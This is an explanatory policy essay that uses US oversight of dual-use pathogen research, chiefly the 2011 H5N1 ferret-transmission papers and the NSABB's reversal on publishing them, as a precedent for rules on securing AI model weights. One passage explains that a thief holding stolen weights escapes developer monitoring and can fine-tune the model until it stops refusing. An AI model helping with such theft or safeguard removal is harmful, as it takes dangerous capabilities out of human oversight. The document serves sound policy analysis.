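# Dual-use biological research oversight as a precedent for securing AI model weights on disputed evidence

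## What are dual-use oversight and AI weight security, and why compare them?

Dual-use research oversight is the set of rules and reviews by which governments, funders and universities decide whether scientists may do biological research that others could use to cause harm, and how much of it they may publish. AI weight security means protecting a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. American officials have worked on dual-use oversight since the anthrax letters of 2001. Weight security became a public policy issue only in the 2020s, partly because people worried that AI models might help someone make biological weapons.

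In both fields, an authority has to act while experts still disagree about the danger. Waiting for them to agree is also a decision, because one possible outcome is permanent. Nobody can recall a published laboratory method, an escaped pathogen that has begun to spread, or weights that a thief has copied. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the US board that reviewed two bird flu papers in 2011, said "You can't unring a bell" on several occasions, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012).

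Permanence alone does not justify restriction, however, because every scientific publication is irreversible and nearly all are harmless or useful. Restriction also does harm, some of it permanent, as when a vaccine comes too late for the people who needed it. But permanence does prevent officials from correcting a lenient decision later. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug after approving it, but an official cannot withdraw a dangerous method once it is published. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how good the evidence is when the official decides, and on what the official does when it is poor. The US government has faced this problem repeatedly with pathogen research since 2011, so its record is worth examining before setting rules for AI.

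### Dual-use research and its risks

The reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed millions of people, is an example of dual-use research. In October 2005, *Science* published a paper by researchers who had rebuilt the virus from its gene sequences. They wrote that their work would help protect the public against future pandemics, but the same information would also help someone who wanted to obtain the virus. The US health secretary consulted an advisory board before the paper came out. The board agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked only that an editorial on the security implications accompany the article (Shea, 2007, *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*). Paul Keim, later the board's acting chair, told *Nature* in 2012 that he had some regrets about that decision and wished the board had had longer to deliberate.

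Such a virus can do harm through accident or deliberate misuse, and officials call the precautions against these biosafety and biosecurity. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices and containment that reduce unintentional exposure to a pathogen or its unintentional release. It defines biosecurity as the protection of dangerous agents, and critical information about them, from theft, misuse and deliberate release. Biosafety has failed if a technician catches the 1918 virus at the bench, and biosecurity has failed if a stranger steals a vial of it or rebuilds it from the published paper. The evidence for the two risks differs in kind, because laboratory accidents happen often enough for researchers to count them and argue about rates, whereas the chance of deliberate misuse depends on the intentions and skills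 of a few people whom nobody has identified. Weight theft resembles the biosecurity problem more closely.

Gain-of-function research has caused most of the controversy over dual-use research. In the broad sense, it covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or enhanced property, and much of it is routine. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that the American Society for Microbiology credits the technique with helping vaccine and cancer research and calls the experiments that raise safety concerns "an extremely small subset" of the field. In the policy debate, the term usually refers to that subset, meaning work that makes a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or able to infect new hosts, such as the 2011 experiments on the H5N1 bird flu virus. People who use the term in different senses often seem to disagree about danger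 when they are talking about different experiments.

### The Fink report and the advisory board

After the anthrax letters, the US government spent billions of dollars preparing for bioterrorism, much of it on pathogen research. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to identify and regulate research that had benefits but also carried bioterror risks. A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink met from April 2002 to January 2003. The National Academies published its findings in 2004 as *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report.

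The committee found that existing rules might well protect laboratory workers and their surroundings from a pathogen, but that the rules did not deal with misuse of the knowledge. Nor did any national or international body have the authority to ask, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. To fill this gap the committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern". They are experiments that would:

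- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of hosts it can infect;
- help it evade diagnosis or detection;
- enable somebody to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

A scientist whose proposal fell into one of these classes would say so on a form and send it to the local biosafety committee. About 400 such committees had registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The local committee would clear most proposals and pass the hard ones up to a national committee, and possibly to the NIH director. Any experiment in one of these classes would need review, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

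For publication, the Fink committee recommended a much looser approach in which scientists and journals would govern themselves. It thought vague government categories of sensitive information would drive researchers away from biodefence, and that this risk was "at present significantly greater" than the risk of inadvertently publishing something dangerous. Another committee could have judged differently which mistake would do more harm. The committee also warned that a purely American system of oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted one too.

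One of its recommendations was a standing national board. The health department promptly chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) on 4 March 2004, the same day the secretary thanked Fink and his colleagues at HHS's *Biosecurity Press Conference* (2004). The board first met on 30 June 2005. It has up to 25 voting members, drawn from biology, medicine, law, security and other fields, and officials from the departments concerned attend without a vote. The charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page lets the board offer only "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations", so it cannot stop an experiment or a publication. In 2007 the board recommended that the government write guidelines for spotting risky projects early, but according to Scientific American, the advice went largely unheeded because scientists resisted cumbersome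 new practices.

The board's most lasting product is its 2007 definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). The board's charter had described dual-use research as any legitimate biological research that someone might misuse against public health or national security, which covers a great deal of ordinary microbiology. DURC is a narrower class. It is, in substance, life-science research that one can reasonably anticipate, on current understanding, will yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than merely imaginable, and the misuse must be possible without a long further programme of research. Experts who accept this definition can still disagree about whether a given paper meets it.

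Those words don't limit the idea to microbes. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) makes this point and rewrites the board's seven categories of experiment for AI systems that produce text. Some of the translations are loose, since persuasive disinformation is not much like a more harmful virus. But the U.S. government has also linked the two subjects. After issuing a new oversight policy in 2024, it asked the NSABB to study computational models in biology, including ways of testing whether AI models can assist with dual-use tasks. In 2026 it left purely computational research out of its ban on funding dangerous pathogen work, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. It also told the White House science office to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

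### Model weights and the five security levels

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The research organisation RAND (2024), which published the standard reference on protecting weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, RAND estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

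This difference in cost makes theft attractive, and the loss of safeguards makes it dangerous. Customers normally reach a model through the developer's servers. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, keep records, and close the account of anyone who seems to be planning harm. Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. A thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or cut off access, and can train the copy further until it stops refusing. RAND found only two prerequisites for such abuse, the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), and noted that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, has pointed out the same loss of monitoring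 in models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. Securing copies of those models is pointless, so weight security concerns only models whose weights the developer has kept private. By 2024, RAND could point to at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

To work out what protection would require, RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty specialists and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff or breaking in with weapons. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. From this work they defined five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

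| Level | Attacker the system should probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
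| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

SL4 requires significant sacrifices of convenience and productivity. At SL5 the developer keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn it into detailed requirements. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. So the evidence about defences is in dispute,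 as well as the evidence about what the models can do.

RAND did not say which models need which level. Its scale relates protective measures to attackers, and someone else must decide how dangerous a model has to be before its developer is obliged to meet SL3 or SL4.

### Terms for judging disputed evidence

That decision usually depends on uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other resources available. If, hypothetically, 10 novices in 100 could finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 16 in 100 could finish it with a model as well, the uplift would be 6 percentage points. A model that recites a textbook perfectly may give no uplift to a person who owns the textbook. The danger of a dual-use paper likewise depends on what it adds to what is already published.

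A trigger is a stated condition that, once met, obliges someone to review, restrict or secure something. The Fink committee's list works as a trigger for review. If a company promised to move to a higher security level once a model reached a certain score on a biology test, that score would be a trigger for security. There is often good reason to set a trigger well short of proof of harm, because security measures can take years to build.

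Rules also differ in what they require when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a rule-in standard, restrictions apply only once somebody has shown danger. Under a rule-out standard, they apply unless somebody has shown that the danger is absent or small. If a trial of a new model is too small to distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one, a developer under a rule-in standard can carry on as before, while one under a rule-out standard must secure the weights until better evidence arrives. RAND raised the possibility of a rule-out approach when it suggested that developers might apply security by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed.

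Both standards need a threshold, either for how much danger is enough to count (rule-in) or for how little is small enough (rule-out). Nobody can show that misuse is impossible, so a rule-out standard that demanded zero risk would in practice be a permanent restriction.

### The biological decisions, 2011 to 2026

The dates below come mainly from *History of Research Oversight Policies*, a chronology by ASPR, the preparedness office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). For the NSABB's votes of 2011 and 2012, this report follows Scientific American.

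- 21 November 2011: the NSABB advised journals to publish the conclusions of two H5N1 papers but to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials.
- 29 March 2012: the government issued its first DURC policy, covering 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment.
- 30 March 2012: the NSABB reversed its advice and recommended publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.
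- February 2013: HHS adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund work expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals.
- 24 September 2014: the government gave research institutions their own duties to identify DURC and reduce its risks.
- October 2014: the government paused funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- January 2017: the White House told departments what kind of review would allow them to lift the pause.
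- December 2017: HHS adopted the P3CO framework, a system of review before funding, and lifted its pause.
- March 2023: the NSABB published proposals for a new oversight framework.
- 2024: the government issued a single policy on DURC and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.
- 5 May 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy.
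- 20 July 2026: the government adopted a policy that prohibits federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research; it released the text on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

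## What did the 2011 bird flu experiments show, and what was disputed?

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when 6 of 18 patients died. It later became established in poultry in parts of Asia, Africa and the Middle East. People catch it mostly from infected birds and very rarely from each other, so it had caused no pandemic. Many scientists feared that it might evolve to spread among people like ordinary flu. According to Scientific American, a panel convened by NIH called in 2006 for experiments on how that could happen. NIH then funded several projects, including one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo.

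Both groups produced viruses that passed between ferrets through the air. Fouchier's group altered H5N1 itself until it spread, while Kawaoka's group made a hybrid of part of H5N1 and a less harmful flu virus. Relatively few genetic changes were enough in both cases. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals, as members of the NSABB wrote in a January 2012 statement (reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza*, 2013).

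Hardly anyone disputed that central result. People disagreed about how dangerous the new viruses were and how much good the knowledge would do, and for months they argued with very little data, because only a small group had read the papers.

### Did the airborne viruses kill ferrets?

Much of the early alarm came from Fouchier's own descriptions. In September 2011 he told a flu conference in Malta that his result was "very bad news, indeed" and that the virus spread through the air as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He also said the virus remained as deadly to ferrets as it had been to birds, according to Scientific American's *Dread Reckoning* (2012). By February 2012 ABC News was reporting that the virus had killed all 40 animals exposed to it through the air.

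At a public meeting in Washington on 29 February 2012, Fouchier gave a much milder account than he had in Malta (Cohen, 2012, *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*). He said that four infected ferrets had passed the virus to three of the four animals in a neighbouring cage, and that in a second round it had reached two out of two. But it multiplied more slowly than seasonal flu and reached much lower levels, so he concluded that it did "not spread yet like a pandemic or seasonal influenza virus". He also said that of eight ferrets infected through the nose, one became severely ill and none died. Six ferrets that received very high doses directly into the lungs did die. None of those that caught the virus through the air became severely ill. *Science* asked him about the discrepancy, and he did not respond.

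Some of the disagreement is about what "lethal" means. A virus can kill at an extreme dose in the lungs and still cause only mild illness when an animal breathes it in, and the second result matters more for a pandemic. All eight ferrets infected by breathing in the virus survived, which was reassuring, but the sample was very small. If the virus killed one infected ferret in five, all eight would still survive about one time in six. The transmission figures were just as uncertain, since infection in three of four animals is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The World Health Organization (WHO) convened both teams and other experts in Geneva in February 2012, and its report described the studies as proof-of-principle experiments that were not designed to measure how severe or how transmissible the viruses were.

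The new account did not settle the matter for those who had to judge it. Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute that had funded both groups, welcomed the clarification but said it was "overwhelmingly less about new data" than about understanding the old data. Cohen reported that *Science* contacted seven of the NSABB's 23 members, and all seven said that, on first impression, their views had not changed. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board, later said he had seen nothing that convinced him Fouchier's mutants were any less virulent than the wild virus. In April Michael Osterholm, another member, wrote that Fouchier had told the board about a further variant that was both airborne and deadly.

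Kawaoka's hybrid virus was less disputed. It did not kill ferrets, and he described it as no more dangerous than the flu strain that caused the mild 2009 pandemic. The board's later votes reflected this difference between the two viruses.

### Would the results hold in people, and could nature produce such a virus?

Researchers use ferrets because flu affects them in some of the same ways it affects people. Sceptics replied that a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among humans, a point raised on virology.ws, the blog of Columbia University virologist Vincent Racaniello. Neither side could test this, because it would be unethical to infect people with such a virus.

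Both sides also relied on ferret results selectively. Fouchier cited an experiment in which ferrets that had already had seasonal flu did not become severely ill from wild H5N1. Nearly everyone has had seasonal flu, so he argued that most people would have some protection too. Osterholm answered that "there's absolutely no data to support that" beyond the animal model, and that plenty of evidence from real patients contradicted it. Yet he and others on the board treated spread among ferrets as a serious warning about people. This apparent inconsistency can be defended, since someone who wants to avoid a catastrophe can reasonably act on an animal result that suggests danger but ask for more evidence before relying on one that suggests safety. But ferret experiments cannot settle which of those errors to risk.

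The experiments did more to answer the question about nature. H5N1 had circulated for years without adapting to people, but its adaptation to ferrets in a laboratory made it much harder to believe that it couldn't. The WHO report said that similar changes could occur in nature, but that the studies did not estimate how likely they were. In June 2012 Russell and colleagues tried to assess that likelihood with a mathematical model of how the virus evolves inside a host. PoultryMed's *Some avian influenza strains only three mutations away from a pandemic* (2012) summarises the work, which found that some wild viruses already carried some of the changes needed for airborne spread between mammals. The model identified factors that would make the remaining changes more or less likely, but it did not provide a forecast.

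H5N1 has since spread between mammals outside the laboratory. Uhart, Vanstreels and colleagues (2024) reported evidence that elephant seals had infected one another in *Epidemiological data of an influenza A/H5N1 outbreak in elephant seals in Argentina*. In 2024 the virus also passed from cow to cow on American dairy farms, and the review *Expanding Horizons* lists mammal-to-mammal spread in several species. These outbreaks support the argument made in 2012 that the natural threat was real. They do not show that wild H5N1 has acquired the ferret viruses' ability to spread through the air, because animals can infect each other by other routes, and they do not show that it can spread easily among people.

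### How deadly is H5N1 in people?

The most heated factual dispute was about the human fatality rate. By February 2012, WHO had counted 584 confirmed cases and 345 deaths, a fatality rate of 59%. The NSABB cited this figure in its January statement and warned of an epidemic of "substantial proportions" if the virus began to spread between people and stayed as virulent.

But a confirmed case was usually someone ill enough to reach a hospital that could test for the virus. A villager who felt unwell for two days and recovered would not be counted. Peter Palese and Taia Wang, virologists at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, argued that there were a great many such people and, in *H5N1 influenza viruses* (2012), called the WHO rate "orders of magnitude too high".

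The fatality rate is the number of deaths divided by the total number of infections, both confirmed and undetected. If deaths stay at 345, each undetected infection added to the count lowers the rate.

| Assumed undetected infections per confirmed case | Total infections | Fatality rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 584 | 59% |
| 1 | 1,168 | 30% |
| 9 | 5,840 | 5.9% |
| 29 | 17,520 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 58,984 | 0.58% |
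| About 1,700 | 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

For comparison, the 1918 pandemic killed about 2% of those infected and the 2009 pandemic about 0.01%. If 29 infections were missed for every confirmed case, H5N1's fatality rate would match that of the 1918 pandemic, which was still a catastrophe. Several hundred thousand infections would have to have been missed for the rate to match that of seasonal flu, which is below 0.1%.

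Researchers looked for the missing infections by testing blood for H5N1 antibodies, which people may carry after they recover. Surveys of people who live near sick poultry, or who have cared for patients, can in principle find infections that no doctor recorded. In February 2012 the two camps published conflicting interpretations of these surveys within a day of each other, which CIDRAP News compared in *Debate on H5N1 death rate and missed cases continues* (2012). Palese's group pooled 20 surveys with 12,677 participants, estimated that 1% to 2% had been infected, and concluded that there must have been millions of infections worldwide. Osterholm and Kelley, in *Mammalian-Transmissible H5N1 Influenza*, used the 13 surveys that met WHO's criteria for a positive test and excluded those from the 1997 Hong Kong outbreak, because that strain differed from later ones. They counted 26 positives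 among 5,487 people (0.47%) and concluded that the surveys supported WHO's fatality rates, which ranged from 30% to 80% by country.

The two groups were closer on the data than their conclusions suggest. When Palese's group also applied WHO's criteria and excluded the 1997 surveys, they too got about 0.5%. The groups disagreed about how to estimate the number of infections worldwide from a percentage of the people surveyed, and neither did this convincingly.

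Wang and Palese pointed out that about a billion people lived in the rural areas of four affected countries. If a tenth of them had been exposed and 1% of those infected, there would have been a million infections. But most surveys had deliberately sought out people who had been close to sick birds or patients, so their infection rate could not be applied to the whole rural population. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, said that the claim of millions "goes far beyond the evidence". Osterholm and Kelley's conclusion was also too strong, because nobody knew how many people had been exposed, and without that number a low infection rate cannot confirm a high fatality rate. If about 3.7 million people had been exposed as heavily as those in their 13 surveys, an infection rate of 0.47% would mean some 17,000 infections and a fatality rate of 2% rather than 59%.

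### Objections to the antibody surveys

The surveys could overcount or undercount infections. Laboratories dilute a blood sample step by step and record the highest dilution at which it still blocks the virus. WHO required a reaction at a dilution of 1 to 80, confirmed by a second kind of test. One survey of 800 Thai villagers, which Racaniello and others cited as evidence of many mild infections, counted a reaction at 1 to 10 as positive. By that measure, 5.6% were positive for one H5N1 strain and 3.5% for another. At a threshold that low, antibodies left by ordinary human flu can look like antibodies to H5N1. Gregory Gray, the survey's senior author, said that his group chose the low threshold to pick up faint traces of old infections, but that it was "a stretch" to say that all the positives were H5N1.

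False positives matter most when real infections are rare. A test that wrongly flags one uninfected person in 200 would produce about 27 positives in a group of 5,487 people, as many as Osterholm and Kelley counted, even if nobody in the group had ever had the virus. WHO's second test is meant to prevent this, but few surveys used the same methods. Maria Van Kerkhove of Imperial College London and her colleagues noted that low levels of apparent antibodies turn up even in populations with no known exposure, according to CIDRAP News' *Debate over H5N1 fatality rate flares again* (2012).

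Wang and Palese replied that the tests were more likely to miss infections than to give false positives. Only about 70% of patients with proven H5N1 tested positive for antibodies, even when doctors knew the date of infection. Antibodies also fade, especially after mild illness. CIDRAP News' *Undetected H5N1 cases seem few, but questions persist* (2012) describes a study in which 10 of 23 samples from people who had never felt ill tested negative 10 to 11 months after exposure. A test built around one strain can also miss antibodies to another. These are good objections, but the known effects are modest. Correcting for a test that finds 70% of infections multiplies the total by about 1.4, whereas reaching Palese's figure of millions would require a factor of well over a thousand. Infections that leave no detectable antibodies could make up some of the difference, but the surveys could not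 count them.

The count of deaths was also too low. Tim Uyeki, an epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave the example of an 11-year-old girl who died in 2004. Her doctors thought she had dengue fever, and by the time they recognised H5N1 in her family, her body had been cremated. The official count included her mother and aunt but not her. Adding missed deaths would raise the fatality rate, so the table exaggerates how quickly the rate falls by holding deaths at 345.

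Most of the flu specialists whom reporters interviewed agreed that the true fatality rate was below 59%, but they did not know by how much and doubted that it was low enough to make the virus harmless. Robert Krug, a virologist at the University of Texas who wanted both papers published in full, said of the true rate, "I don't know what it is. And I don't think he [Palese] does either."

### How much did the fatality rate matter?

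A wide range of estimates of H5N1's fatality rate would have led to the same decision about the papers. Osterholm and Kelley argued that even if the rate were 10 to 20 times lower, an H5N1 pandemic would be worse than that of 1918. Lipsitch assumed 100 missed infections for every known case, a figure he did not believe, and found that the risk of death would still be about 60 times that of the 2009 pandemic. When Van Kerkhove, Lipsitch and others made a similar argument with a 60-fold undercount, Wang and Palese called the number arbitrary. The number was arbitrary, but any other multiplier in the tens would have led to much the same conclusion. Only an undercount in the hundreds or thousands would have made H5N1 look about as deadly as a familiar flu.

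Lipsitch concluded from this that as long as the experts are divided, responsible planners should allow for the chance that "the optimists are wrong". This is close to a rule-out standard, but it doesn't by itself determine what to do about a paper. Someone who takes the worst case seriously might restrict the paper to keep it from terrorists, or publish it to help laboratories watch for the changes it describes in wild birds.

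Another problem was that the fatality rate describes a bird virus in the few people who catch it. Better surveys could not have shown how deadly the virus would be after adapting to people, and flu scientists generally said they could not predict whether it would be milder.

Later evidence has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) reviewed 66 surveys in *Serological evidence of human infections with highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1) virus*. They estimated that 3.3% of exposed people had antibodies in the 1997 Hong Kong studies, compared with 0.1% in studies from 2001 to 2017, and concluded that mild and symptomless infections were uncommon. This supports Osterholm's decision to leave out the 1997 data. But the reviewers gave most of the surveys the second-lowest of four quality grades, and researchers cannot calculate a fatality rate from these percentages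 without knowing how many people were exposed.

Some findings, however, suggest that bird flu infections can far outnumber confirmed cases. *Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Virus in Egypt* cites a study that found antibodies in 2% of its participants at about the strict WHO dilution. If that rate held for every Egyptian exposed to poultry, there would have been several hundred thousand infections. For H7N9, a different bird flu, *Population seroprevalence of antibody to influenza A(H7N9) virus, Guangzhou, China* estimated 64,000 infections in one city in early 2014, where laboratories had confirmed 20. The uncertainty range was 7,300 to 190,000, and even the lower end is hundreds of times the confirmed number. Palese's idea was therefore plausible for bird flu in general, although the H5N1 surveys gave it little support.

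The fatality rate among confirmed cases has fallen only slightly. Siddiqui, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *The Missouri H5 flu case*, give 904 cases and 464 deaths from 2003 to September 2024, a fatality rate of 51%. The American outbreaks that began in 2024 cannot establish the rate in 2012, because they involve a branch of the virus that became widespread only in the 2020s. Mild illness in a dairy worker infected with that branch would be weak evidence of how severe an earlier strain was in Vietnamese or Indonesian villagers.

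### Did the findings help surveillance and vaccines?

Supporters of the research argued that if laboratories knew which genetic changes let H5N1 spread between mammals, they could check samples from birds and patients for those changes and raise the alarm early. The experts at WHO's February meeting agreed that the results could make surveillance more sensitive, and said the results might also help researchers develop vaccines. Virology.ws' *H5N1 facts not fear* (2012) recounts a similar argument by Palese and Wang, that continued surveillance was all the more important if only a few mutations were needed.

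Osterholm and Kelley doubted that vaccines would arrive in time to make much difference. In the 2009 pandemic, an ample supply reached Americans only after the second wave had subsided, and the CDC estimated that the vaccine prevented just 200 to 520 deaths in the United States. This was a strong objection to treating vaccines as a reason not to worry about misuse, but a weaker objection to relying on surveillance, because an earlier warning would give manufacturers more time.

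The NSABB accepted that the findings had value, so in November it had advised restricting only the methods and data, not the conclusions. The disagreement was about how much more benefit would come from giving everyone the details. WHO's experts answered that surveillance laboratories were spread across many countries and that nobody had a workable way to send them the details confidentially.

The spread of H5N1 among seals and cattle supports the warning that the virus could adapt to mammals, but the board had already wanted to publish that warning. Evidence for full publication would have to be more specific, such as a laboratory that used the published details to recognise a dangerous change in a wild virus and acted sooner as a result. Supporters did pursue this use of the work, and *Use of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Gain-Of-Function Studies* (2014), a perspective in the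 journal *mBio*, discusses it. But to show that open publication made the difference, they would also have to show that the same laboratory could not have got the details under restricted access.

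## Why did the US advisory board reverse its advice on publication?

In November 2011 nobody on the NSABB supported publishing either bird flu paper in full. In March 2012 all 18 voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 supported doing the same with Fouchier's. Both authors had revised their papers by then, but that was only part of the reason for the change. The board had also heard a secret intelligence briefing, and officials had concluded that they could not carry out the compromise the board first proposed. A member could therefore have had reason to switch to supporting publication while still thinking the work dangerous.

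### The advice to redact

Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, told an April 2012 hearing that the papers had arrived for their first review the previous October with a very tight deadline (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). In November, the board unanimously opposed full publication, then recommended by a split vote that the journals print only redacted papers, without the details needed to repeat the experiments (Keim, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, 2012). The members who voted against redaction presumably wanted to withhold more, since they had just opposed full publication too.

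The board published its reasons in January 2012, in a statement that the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council later reprinted. It found the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and judged that it exceeded the benefits of full publication. It did not estimate how likely misuse was, and said any estimate would depend on the intentions and abilities of people who wish to do harm and on how well prepared the public was. The board therefore applied something close to a rule-out standard, recommending a restriction because the worst outcome would be so bad, without evidence that anyone was working towards it. It called its recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and said it had considered the harm such a precedent might do.

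The advisory board's main concern was deliberate misuse. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board also worried about accidents in other laboratories that might try to repeat the work, but this was secondary, at least at first.

HHS accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and journals in December as a request. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to require more. The journals and authors agreed reluctantly. According to CTV News, their condition was that the government set up a system for giving the missing details to health authorities and flu researchers who needed them. No such system existed yet, but the government said it was working on one.

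### The WHO meeting of February 2012

WHO had its own reason to be concerned. In May 2011, after several years of difficult negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework for sharing flu viruses. Countries where dangerous strains circulate would send samples abroad, and the recipients would share the resulting benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their samples through WHO's network before the framework existed. A government that had sent viruses abroad might well hesitate to send more if it learned that Washington wanted to restrict access to what scientists had discovered with them.

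On 16 and 17 February, 22 people met at WHO in Geneva. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, Keim, representatives of the NIH institute that had paid for the research, and people from countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. WHO asked them to find practical answers about access to the findings and the handling of the viruses, and to leave the broader social questions for another meeting.

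The participants concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. Nobody yet knew who would qualify to see the missing details, which organisation would choose those people, how it would deliver the details, or whether they would stay confidential. International agreement on all this would take time, and the participants considered the public health need urgent. They also thought redaction would conceal little, because both research groups had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, said in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

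These arguments partly conflict. If a competent scientist could easily fill the gaps, so could many of the scientists who needed the details for surveillance, and redaction would have done little to hinder surveillance or prevent misuse. The case against redaction is strongest if the laboratories monitoring H5N1 in poorer countries were less able to reconstruct the details than the people the board feared. That is possible, but the meeting's report does not show it.

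Participants at the WHO meeting preferred, on public health grounds, to publish in full after a campaign to explain the work to the public and a review of biosafety and biosecurity. According to CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction WHO meeting*, only Keim and Anthony Fauci disagreed with full publication. Keim said the flu scientists' opinion was critical, but that they were "only part of the global community" that needed a say. David Fidler, a security law specialist at Indiana University, said the deadlock remained because the US government had not changed its position, and that the others had agreed to a delay in the hope that it would.

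### The board's rule and the March vote

The government then reconvened the board for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. The members read the revised papers, questioned the authors, and heard from officials, flu specialists and journal editors. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the rule they applied. The board supports unrestricted publication unless one of two conditions holds:

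- someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety;
- the risks of misuse are so great that no amount of potential benefit could justify them.

The board released a shorter statement, NSABB (2012), on the last day of the meeting. It mentions only direct misuse and requires the risk to be "immediate" rather than near-term.

Under this rule, anyone who wants to restrict a paper must justify the restriction. In November the board had instead weighed a very large possible harm against the benefits, without asking how soon anyone could cause that harm. The March rule is mostly a rule-in standard, because it favours publication when the evidence on direct misuse is inconclusive. The exception for overwhelming risk allows a more cautious judgement, but the threshold is very high, and none of the majority's written findings addresses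 the exception separately.

The board did not define "significant" or "near-term", and the time limit is poorly suited to a decision that nobody can reverse. A paper that is too difficult for a malicious reader this year will still be available in ten years, when the techniques may be cheaper and more people may have learned them. A short horizon makes sense if officials can use the time to prepare vaccines or other defences, but otherwise it leaves out much of the risk.

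The members agreed unanimously on Kawaoka's paper. On Fouchier's, they disagreed about nearly every step of the argument.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority (12 members) | Minority (6 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Would it enable misuse soon? | It did not appear to | Yes, "immediately and directly" |
| How dangerous were the viruses? | The mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne between ferrets | The airborne viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain they came from |
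| Would the findings help surveillance? | They might improve monitoring, the assessment of circulating strains and vaccine planning, though this needed more research | Wild viruses might evolve differently, and watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones |
| How much would openness help preparedness? | Withholding could damage the international cooperation on which preparedness depends | Cooperation was essential, but the full benefits were unlikely to come soon |

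Both sides had read the same manuscript but reached opposite conclusions. A paper is dangerous in this sense only if it tells readers how to make something and that thing is harmful. In their written findings, the two sides differed mainly on the second condition, how harmful Fouchier's viruses were. The ferret results supported both views, since the virus had killed only animals that received high doses directly into the lungs. Keim told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the small number of ferrets left the data "less than definitive in some cases".

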